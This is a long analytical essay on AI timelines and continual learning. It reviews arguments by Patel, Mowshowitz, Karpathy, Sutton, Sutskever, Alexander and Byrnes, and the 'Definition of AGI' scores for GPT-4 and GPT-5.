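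Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning plus a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's podcast tools. He suggested that no company sold this as an easy feature because developers had simpler ways to improve their products. If Greenblatt is right, Patel's main example shows a gap in the products more than a limit of the models.

### Mowshowitz calls it a "skill issue"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the essay almost line by line in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He accepted that nobody had solved continual learning, but thought Patel had given up on the alternatives too early.

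If a few paragraphs of Patel's writing are enough for a model to start helping, somebody can save good examples and load them at the start of every session. This answers the essay-writing case directly, since the model sees the original examples instead of a summary that leaves things out. For Claude Code's habit of undoing improvements, Patel's critic suggested writing a comment in the code to explain why a line is there, as programmers already do, though he admitted that he hadn't tried it. He even defended the saxophone notes. A user can send the same student in as often as they like, with a million words of notes and purpose-built tools, and he was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play well.

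That robot would be impressive, but building it would take a team of engineers, and Patel's complaint was that each small skill needs its own project. Mowshowitz replied that people also take a lot of time and money to train. An American doctor needs a degree, four years of medical school and then a subsidised residency. He cited an estimate from Claude that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of that learning done on the job. Few companies had put anything like that effort into an AI system. The comparison supports his case most when one trained model can serve thousands of employers, and least when the knowledge applies only to a single office.

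He was also more optimistic about taxes. A tax return breaks down into steps that can be checked separately, such as finding a receipt or filling in a form, so a model could be trained without waiting hours for a result. Human accountants also make mistakes, and those at a prestigious firm once left his city tax out of his return. He said he would bet on the earlier side of both of Patel's dates.

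Matt Reardon objected that Patel was making the common mistake of thinking that the work you know best is harder than average to automate. Mowshowitz partly agreed, saying that Patel does unusual work unusually well and that most office time is spent on more routine tasks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave high odds to long timelines, but he thought the inability to learn on the job was the sort of limitation that lasts until somebody finds a trick, like the one that led to reasoning models.

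### December 2025: why train in skills that a model could learn at work?

Six months later, Patel (2025) argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' spending contradicts short timelines. The companies were paying a whole industry of suppliers to build training environments in which models practise tasks like using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. Patel reasoned that if models will soon learn such tasks on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close.

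Patel gave an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image recognition is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has a hundred other small judgements to make, many of which change from day to day. He argued that nobody would pay for a separate training project for each one, whereas an employer can explain the task to a person.

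Patel answered two objections. The first was that training a model once is cheaper than having every copy learn the same thing again. He granted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is particular to one company. The second came from Kokotajlo, who argued that companies only need to train a model that is good at AI research, which will then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that a company that believed this wouldn't bother to teach its models to use PowerPoint.

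The spending is weaker evidence than Patel claimed. A company that expects models to learn on the job by 2030 still has software to sell in 2026, and training models to use Excel may pay for itself long before 2030. So the purchases suggest only that AI companies didn't expect models to learn on the job within a year or two. In the same essay, Patel forecast that the companies would release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

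### June 2026: a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable

His contradiction also left out the possibility that training on enough different tasks might teach a model to handle new ones, including tasks that take weeks. Patel took this up the following June in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he described it as the main bet AI companies were making. He thought it was an open question whether it would work, but the slow progress of computer use made him doubtful.

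Computer use improved more slowly than programming, even though a computer can easily check a tax return or whether an online order went through. Patel's explanation was that reinforcement learning needs tasks to be not only checkable but also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

For programming this is simple. The developer takes a code repository (the folder of files that make up a program), removes a feature, and makes a thousand identical copies. A thousand agents each try to put the feature back, and an automatic test checks the results. Because everything else is the same, any difference in the results comes from what the agents did, and training can make the successful actions more likely. When an attempt goes wrong, the developer deletes the copy.

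A developer can't send a thousand agents through the checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Even if it didn't, stock and prices would change between attempts, and some of the orders would be real. Developers can build imitations of shopping sites and of programs like Gmail, but in mid-2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Patel expected that AI would get good enough at programming to build the imitations itself, and that computer use would then improve quickly.

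He didn't expect this to help with starting a business or winning an election. The result comes months or years later, and nobody can run the election again with one decision changed. His example was Lyndon Johnson's win in the 1948 Texas Senate race. No developer can build a training environment for that, so a model would have to learn from a small amount of messy experience, as Johnson did.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the same condition in November 2025, saying that a model can practise a task only if the environment is "resettable", allows many attempts and gives a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025). Patel used this condition to explain the delay in computer use. He acknowledged that the delay had other causes, such as the shortage of recorded computer use and the amount of context that video takes up, so the delay alone doesn't prove his explanation. It would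 be good evidence for his explanation if models became much better at using computers soon after imitation websites became cheap.

Repetition matters so much because models learn little from each example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimated how little by comparing models with people. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much and perhaps close to a million times.

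Some people expect bigger models to close this gap, since bigger models do learn more from the same data. Patel answered with a standard formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Adding weights shrinks only the middle term. If a model starts with the most efficient balance of size and data, making it infinitely large removes that term and lets the model reach the same error with about a tenth of the data. That tenfold saving is far too small to close a gap of thousands or more. However, the formula describes pretraining, not how quickly a finished model learns within a session, which Patel acknowledged had been improving.

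### How the premises have held up

Patel was right to doubt the most optimistic forecast for computer use. In 2025 Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas told him to expect reliable agents by the end of 2026 that could do someone's taxes from a one-sentence request. In mid-2026, Patel still found computer use well behind programming, though he was giving his judgement rather than a measurement, and the bet on his business's taxes runs until 2028.

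The claim that users can teach a model only in words was still mostly true a year later, though the products had become more elaborate. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, describes external memory stored in large collections of text files. The results were often clumsy. For example, Claude's memory might lead it to end an answer about fruit flies by relating them to the user's job search. Pathways AI also found that models still had worse judgement than an intern in many parts of software engineering, even though they solved very hard problems.

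Patel's argument is weaker for office work. In June 2026 he conceded that much of what an accountant or analyst does is common to thousands of offices, so a developer can train a model to do it beforehand, and that AI companies' revenue suggested this was worth a great deal. The training is very wasteful, but the developer spreads its cost over billions of sessions. The premise that workers are valuable mainly for what they learn on the job therefore seems true of some jobs and much less true of others. This doesn't show that models can replace whole employees, and Patel still thought that even software engineers regularly meet problems unlike anything in the training data.

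According to a sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), his podcast team uses xAI's Grok Bot as a producer. When an editor posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and finds the moments that Patel's notes refer to. This is weak evidence against his original complaint, because xAI paid for the message and matching notes to a transcript takes much less judgement than editing.

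Patel also treated slow adoption as evidence that models lack important abilities. In December he dismissed as "cope" the usual explanation that companies take a long time to adopt any technology. Borrowing a point from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants become useful almost at once. A true AGI, he added, would be even easier to take on because it could read a company's files in minutes. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues instead that deployment depends on much besides capability. The comparison with immigrants is a good argument that a real AGI would spread fast, but it doesn't show that missing abilities explain all of the delay today. A hospital might hesitate to use a perfectly capable system because nobody has settled who is liable for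 its mistakes.

### Why solving it would matter so much

Patel has always combined doubts about the next few years with very high expectations for what follows. Copies of a model can share what they learn, whereas an accountant can't copy ten years' experience into a colleague's head. If a model worked in thousands of different jobs and its developer merged the lessons, it would in effect be learning all those jobs at once. Patel thought such a model might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved the algorithms. He estimated in June 2026 that companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for customers, and almost none of that work teaches the models anything.

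Greenblatt gave a reason to expect a less sudden change. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while developers would soon use 10²⁷ for one training run, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people and used that much computation would immediately be far beyond them. He concluded that early models with this ability will probably either learn less from each example than people do or need much more computing power.

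Patel also came to expect more gradual progress. In December 2025 he predicted diminishing returns from learning on the job, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their clients but the millionth would learn very little. He also thought competitors would copy any breakthrough within months, so no company would get a decisive lead. Customers may be another limit, since a law firm that has spent a year training its AI assistant will probably not want the lessons merged into a model that its rivals use.

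Some effects of continual learning wouldn't depend on speed. Patel (2026) pointed out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that current safety regulation assumes a developer finishes training a model before releasing it, which would no longer be true if models kept learning after release.

### Patel's forecast moves to 2030

In November 2026 Patel shortened his forecast but still held that models cannot learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said such AI was most of a decade away.

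Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and two years later they were settling open questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. They did this without much ability to invent theories or come up with deep questions. Patel thinks AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better. He also cited METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI.

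The argument about repeatable tasks, which had made Patel pessimistic about AI in business and politics, is a reason for optimism about AI research. A developer can start the same small training experiment a thousand times and measure each result automatically, so AI research may be one of the jobs that models can practise most easily.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", but he no longer thinks they need those abilities to do AI research. He argues that automated research could fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and he expects that progress to give models the ability to learn on the job. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in 2025, which Patel rejected that December.

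Cindy Wu objected that somebody first has to define progress in a way a model can't cheat, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel suggested some measures, including how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. This test comes close to directly measuring the missing ability to keep learning, and a developer can copy a video game as easily as a code repository. But mastering a game is still very different from learning a job over six months in an editing room.

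Some of the people who replied to Patel in 2025 had also changed their forecasts. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027 by late November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and complained that people who had just shortened their timelines should have done so months before. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on the podcast, was less convinced, giving about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 and a median of 2040 for full automation.

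## Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever on why AGI needs new research

Patel interviewed three prominent AI researchers in 2025: Richard Sutton in September, Andrej Karpathy in October and Ilya Sutskever in November. All three thought AGI needs something that bigger versions of existing models won't provide. They disagreed about what is missing and whether continual learning is the main problem or only part of it.

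### Karpathy's decade

Some people in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that this would instead be the decade of agents. He used "agent" to mean something a company could use like an employee or an intern. He used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, every day and found them impressive, but they couldn't yet fill that role. They weren't intelligent enough, they were weak at operating a computer and at handling anything besides text, and they lacked continual learning, so they didn't remember what people told them. He thought it would take about ten years to work through all of these problems.

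Fortune (2025) reported Karpathy's remark as a forecast that AGI was at least a decade away, and the episode's title is similar, but in the exchange he was talking about useful agents. He may see little difference between the two, since he also said he had wanted AGI to be "something like an accountant" that works in the real world. After the interview, he wrote that people should see ten years to AGI as optimistic.

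When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions: "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." This is a weak argument, but two of his experiences help explain it.

The first was Universe, an early OpenAI project in which Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. An agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Computer-use agents became feasible only once developers could build them on language models, which already have useful representations of what is on the page. Karpathy concluded that researchers had several times tried to build the complete agent before they had the parts it depended on.

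The second was a reconstruction of a neural network that Yann LeCun built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Karpathy found that 33 years of better algorithms halved its error. To reduce the error further, he needed ten times as much data and much longer training. He concluded that progress comes from many things improving together, which makes it less likely that a single discovery will produce AGI.

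His account of continual learning starts by comparing a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context window to working memory. Patel quantified the difference using the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its weights hold roughly 0.07 bits per token of training text. For each token in its context window, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, some 35 million times as much. The comparison helps to explain why a model can discuss a chapter in its context window much better than a book it saw only in training, although storage isn't the same as learning and much of the stored data is probably redundant.

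Karpathy thinks that people build up something like a context window during the day, and that during sleep the brain distils part of it into its own weights. Language models have no such stage. He imagined one in which a model would review what had happened, generate practice material from it and train a small set of extra weights for each user. Patel asked whether the ability to keep learning might emerge if developers used reinforcement learning across many sessions, as in-context learning had emerged from pretraining. Karpathy doubted it, because a model begins every session from the same state.

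He also doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code covering every step of building a small version of ChatGPT, and coding agents had been little help. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He said they were bad at code that nobody had written before, and agreed that this was part of why his timelines were longer than other people's. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later pointed the other way, so this evidence went out of date faster than the rest of his case.

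### Sutton: learning is not an extra feature

Sutton helped to create reinforcement learning and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an influential essay arguing that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He disagrees with the many people who read it as a defence of scaling language models, because these models get their abilities from what people have written.

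In pretraining, the correct answer is whatever a person wrote next. If a model predicts an engineer's statement that a bridge design will hold, it is scored on matching the engineer's words, whether or not the design would work. Sutton thinks a learner needs a goal in the world so that it can judge its actions by their results. A system that only imitates has no such goal, so it has no basis for learning from what happens after it acts.

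Reinforcement learning with automatic checks partly answers this objection. A model that trains on programming tasks does have a goal, passing the tests, and it learns to reach that goal by trial and error. But developers choose the tasks, and the learning stops at release, which Sutton considers a serious gap. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He adds that the term "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because nobody thought of learning as a special phase that ends.

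By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. It aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. Its target is a mind with a trillion parameters (weights) that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Sutton estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and bases this on continual backpropagation, a training method he helped develop.

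Oak Lab's approach rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and has to keep changing. For example, a courier in a large city can't know the state of every street, so she learns the district she is working in and lets the rest fade. When she moves to another district, she needs a different approximation, even if the city hasn't changed. A bigger memory would help her, but it still couldn't hold most of the city.

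The hypothesis also explains why Sutton and Javed call synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake". A simulator is part of the world and much simpler than the whole, so an agent that trains in one also learns its simplifications. Sutton and Javed therefore disagree with companies that build imitation shopping sites for their models to practise on, and probably with Karpathy, whose substitute for sleep relies on generated practice material.

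If the hypothesis is true, a frozen model will always fall behind somewhere, though this could happen quickly or slowly. A tax adviser who updates her knowledge once a year may do well, but a trader who did the same would be useless. A company that releases a new model every few months could therefore accept the hypothesis and still argue that its releases are frequent enough for most work. That argument doesn't cover knowledge specific to one office, which a general release won't contain.

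### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy heard the interview with Sutton and disagreed. He described Sutton's aim as building animals, and said companies are building something more like ghosts, because it imitates the documents that people put on the internet.

Karpathy doubts that animals learn from scratch in the way Sutton's programme requires. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so the ability must come from evolution. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer, so he treats pretraining as a "crappy" substitute that gives a system enough knowledge and ability to begin learning from rewards. Universe failed because it lacked such a starting point.

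Patel defended Sutton by arguing that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. He concluded that evolution must mostly pass on a method of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He said that pretraining both fills a model with facts and builds general machinery for solving problems. He suspected that the facts get in the way because models rely on them in unfamiliar situations, and he hoped researchers could remove many of them and keep the problem-solving machinery, which he called the cognitive core.

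The zebra example is a good argument against learning everything from scratch, but a weaker one against continual learning, since a zebra also learns after birth, such as where to find water. Both men could be right if pretraining is a practical way to start but systems need to keep learning afterward.

### Sutskever: the models generalise badly

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left to found Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that he found it hard to reconcile the models' success on difficult tests with their modest effect on the economy. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

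Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version of the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects developers also design training tasks with well-known tests in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness.

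Sutskever said the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that a teenager has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the strange mistakes models make. He treated this as obvious and offered no measurement. Patel's later comparison of how much text models and people learn from gives some idea of the size of the gap.

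He thought better reinforcement learning would help but wouldn't solve this. Karpathy complained that training rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, and compared it to sucking supervision through a straw. Sutskever discussed a partial remedy called a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong without waiting for the end of the game. But he thought a value function mostly saves time, and that a system could eventually learn all the same things without it.

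Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. Companies found scaling attractive because more data and computing power reliably produced a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. He thought making everything 100 times bigger would still make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do, so researchers would have to go back to trying out ideas, with much larger computers than before. The steady rise in Epoch's index since then doesn't settle whether he was right, because the index doesn't show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new methods.

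Sutskever also questioned what AGI means. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reposted a passage in which he says that a human being is not an AGI, because humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He pictures a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn. His company's model would likewise do much of its learning in deployment. Such a system would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI on the day of its release, because it couldn't yet do any profession well, but it might meet it after some time at work.

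Sutskever gave a different diagnosis in 2023, when Patel asked him what would be to blame if language models turned out to have little economic value. He thought that outcome unlikely, but said the reason would be poor reliability, because users would have to check everything. Poor generalisation, his later diagnosis, could be the cause of that unreliability, so it may be a deeper version of his first answer.

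### If models could learn every night

Transformer fairly counts Sutskever as agreeing with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, but their views differ. Suppose a laboratory could update a model's weights every night from the day's work without making it forget anything.

If models could keep learning, Karpathy would presumably consider one problem solved, but an agent that remembered what its employer said might still be bad at using a computer. Sutton's view would depend on what the model learned from. Training every night on more human writing would make it a better-informed imitator, and he would still want an agent that pursues goals and learns from the results.

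In Sutskever's view, the model might remember every lesson but learn the wrong thing from each. It might remember the manager's correction about her company's financial year, for example, but generalise so poorly that it still gets the third quarter wrong. A model that generalised as well as the manager does might need only a short note.

These three explanations are hard to tell apart by a system's behaviour, because in each case it would fail to improve with practice. The poor results on Epoch's board game, for instance, fit all three. A more informative test would give a model complete, well-organised records of its earlier attempts. If the model still didn't improve, poor memory would probably not be the cause.

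### Learning too slowly to be useful

Another objection is that a model could learn continually and still fall far short of AGI because it needs too many examples. The usual definitions of continual learning don't require a system to learn quickly.

A reader of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten considered what it would be like to employ a system that learns continually but 100 times more slowly than a person. Where an employee needs to see a task five or ten times, the system would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, and somebody would have to correct it 200 times before it changed a habit. The reader concluded that nobody could work with such a system, and that continual learners will become useful only once they learn efficiently from each example. The reader still expected models that don't learn after release to disrupt a good deal of office work.

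This seems right for one agent in one office. It's less convincing when thousands of copies do similar work, because 500 corrections spread over 1,000 offices might arrive in a morning. A developer could also turn one correction into hundreds of practice examples, much as Karpathy imagined. But pooling doesn't help with what only one manager knows, and generated examples help only if the model understands the correction well enough to produce good ones. So the objection is strongest for the local knowledge that Patel thinks makes employees valuable, while a model that learns slowly could still be worth having for skills that many employers need.

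### Alexander: a new paradigm could come soon

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AGI isn't necessarily decades away even if it needs a new method. He grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take.

He estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years before he wrote, so his median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so his median wait for an advance as important as that is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within five.

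Alexander doesn't state a formula, but his figures fit the standard one. If the last advance came *a* years ago, the chance that no new one arrives in the next *t* years is:

P(no advance within *t* years) = a / (a + t)

Setting this to 75% gives *t* = a/3, which is 3 years for transformers and a little over 5 for deep learning. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3*a* years, which is 27 years for transformers and 48 for deep learning. Alexander mentions this long tail but uses only the early end of the distribution. That is enough to support preparing, since a 25% chance of AGI technology within five years is a good reason to do so, but the distribution also gives substantial probability to the long timelines he is arguing against.

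The result depends heavily on the starting date. Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting for 37 years, since 1989, so Lindy's Law gives a median of another 37 years and a 25% chance of a solution within about 12. Alexander's best reply is that the field has grown enormously, so counting years understates recent effort. If the total work done on the problem were doubling every four years, counting work instead of years would cut the median wait from 37 years to four. Lindy's Law provides no way to choose between the two counts, and most of the answer depends on that choice.

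He also argues that a new method would spread quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. He adds that laboratories have little reason to gamble on alternatives while bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, before scaling resumes from where it stopped. He therefore thinks extrapolating current progress is the best forecast even if language models are a dead end.

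The first of these is persuasive, at least for a method that runs well on existing hardware. The second assumes that one of the proposals works. Karpathy says that much of the field spent two to four years on game-playing agents, with plenty of talent and money, and that this was a misstep because an essential part didn't exist yet.

### Byrnes: imitation does not teach a model to learn

Some of Alexander's readers answered him with an argument Steven Byrnes made in March 2026. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from systems that clearly do learn, such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games. Each system has a rule that permanently changes its weights, and the system gets better the longer the rule runs. It can start with random weights and reach expert level without an expert to copy.

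A transformer could be trained to predict every move of such a program as it learns the video game Breakout, from its first clumsy attempts through a million rounds of improvement, and then be frozen and left to play. Byrnes accepts that imitation can capture how a player behaves at a given level of skill, but he doesn't think it can capture how the player learns. The original program improved through a huge number of changes to its weights, and the transformer would have to reproduce their effect with weights that never change. He thinks the only practical way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run it.

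Byrnes applies this to language models with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text containing no linear algebra, then given a textbook on the subject in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't build on the ideas. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrices, and a student comes to understand them through changes in her brain over weeks. The model would have to make sense of the whole book afresh for each token it writes. Its own notes wouldn't help, because they would be more unfamiliar text. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment.

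One commenter objected that this underestimates what notes can do. A model can work out an idea, write a clear explanation and then build on it, so its reasoning isn't limited to what it can compute while producing one token. Reinforcement learning could reward notes that work well. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but added that automating AI research may require few ideas as new as linear algebra once was, because the basic concepts are already in the training data. This matters for timelines because models that can improve AI with existing concepts might find the missing learning method themselves.

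Byrnes's argument is also narrower than some people make it. One reader of Alexander's essay took the argument to mean that a continual learner has to be trained as one from the start. Another pointed out that Byrnes sets aside whether developers could convert a language model into a continual learner by changing how they train it after pretraining. Byrnes believes they can't, but his post doesn't argue for that. Karpathy's nightly distillation would be such a conversion, and because it changes the weights, Byrnes's argument about frozen weights doesn't rule it out.

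Byrnes doesn't contradict Alexander on the main question either. He expects somebody to invent a real continual learning algorithm eventually, and Alexander had already assumed that AGI needs something new. They differ most over what happens after that. If developers can add the new method to existing models, Alexander can reasonably expect scaling to resume where it stopped. If they have to start again with a different kind of learner, they could reuse the computers but perhaps little of what the old models had learned, and extrapolating from language models would be much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive.

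## The definition of AGI that scored GPT-5 at 57%

Karpathy, Sutton and Sutskever all said that something was missing from existing models, but none of them measured how much. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure it. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on ten such abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, the part of the definition that tests continual learning. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

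### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one kind of memory test usually do well on another, both tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

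Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory and co-wrote the definition, has listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the AGI definition leaves out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch, and derives its ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth ten points.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
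|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number heard two days ago | 0 | 0 |
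| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some versions of the paper give GPT-5 a score of 58%. The difference comes from working memory, where the summary lists five points but the scores for the separate parts add up to four. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition gives 57%.

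"A Definition of AGI" weights the abilities equally to reward breadth, and because its authors didn't know which abilities matter most in a machine. A person's score on a reasoning test predicts their scores on other mental tests quite well, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight, but the paper points out that the same may not be true of AI.

The points for each ability are split among narrower skills. For example, a model gets both points for geometry if it answers more than 95% of the geometry questions in a standard mathematics benchmark, provided it hasn't memorised them. Four points for pattern-finding depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which the person picks the shape that completes a grid. The puzzles come from two private sets, each presented both as pictures and in words. For each form, a model gets no points if it does worse than the average person,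 one if it does better, and two if it reaches the top tenth.

These cut-offs make the score change in jumps. A model earns four points only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without looking anything up. A model that cut its rate of false answers from 30% to 6% would be far more reliable but gain no points. People also grade the definition's tasks by hand, and the authors accept that different graders may reach different totals, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

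### What the memory test asks

To test long-term memory storage, an examiner gives the system some information, then asks about it in a new session after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. External tools such as internet search must be off. Of the ten points, four are for linking things (such as a face and a name), three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall.

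In one example, the examiner teaches the system an invented cipher and later asks it to encrypt a message using only the cipher's name. In another, a user mentions that they now weigh 160 pounds instead of 155. A week later the user asks for their body mass index, and the system has to use the new weight without a reminder.

The sales manager's correction about her company's financial year would come under "personalization adherence", which covers rules, preferences and corrections specific to a user or project. This category is worth one point out of 100, so a model that forgets every correction its users make can still score 99% if it gets everything else right.

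GPT-5's zero depends partly on what the examiner counts as an external tool. A chatbot that saves notes about its users might well remember someone's weight a week later. The test checks only what the system remembers, so the chatbot could pass if the examiner allowed the notes. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is loading everything into a long context window, which they say takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might take the form of a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

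The test also requires much less than Patel does. A system that remembered a phone number, a story and a seven-step procedure would earn a lot of points, but it might edit videos no better after six months than on its first day.

### "AGI's Last Bottlenecks"

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, used the scores to forecast when a model will meet it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort possible advances into three sizes. The smallest is "business-as-usual" research and engineering. Next is a "standard breakthrough", comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, and the largest is a "paradigm shift", comparable to the pretrained transformer. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except continual learning. Their evidence varies by ability:

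- **Vision.** On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%.
- **Working memory.** GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are. Models already match people at holding text in mind.
- **Reasoning.** Top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles in words, so the remaining problem is probably seeing the puzzle.
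- **Hallucinations.** GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, but Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.
- **Hearing and speech.** A small startup, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the leading companies, which suggests that those companies hadn't made voice a priority.

This is good evidence for most of the list. It is weakest for intuitive physics, which the definition tests by asking whether a video is physically plausible. The best models barely beat chance on this test. Khoja and Hiscott write that it "would not surprise us" if general progress fixed this, but they have no upward trend to support that expectation, and a model can't get full marks for visual perception without intuitive physics.

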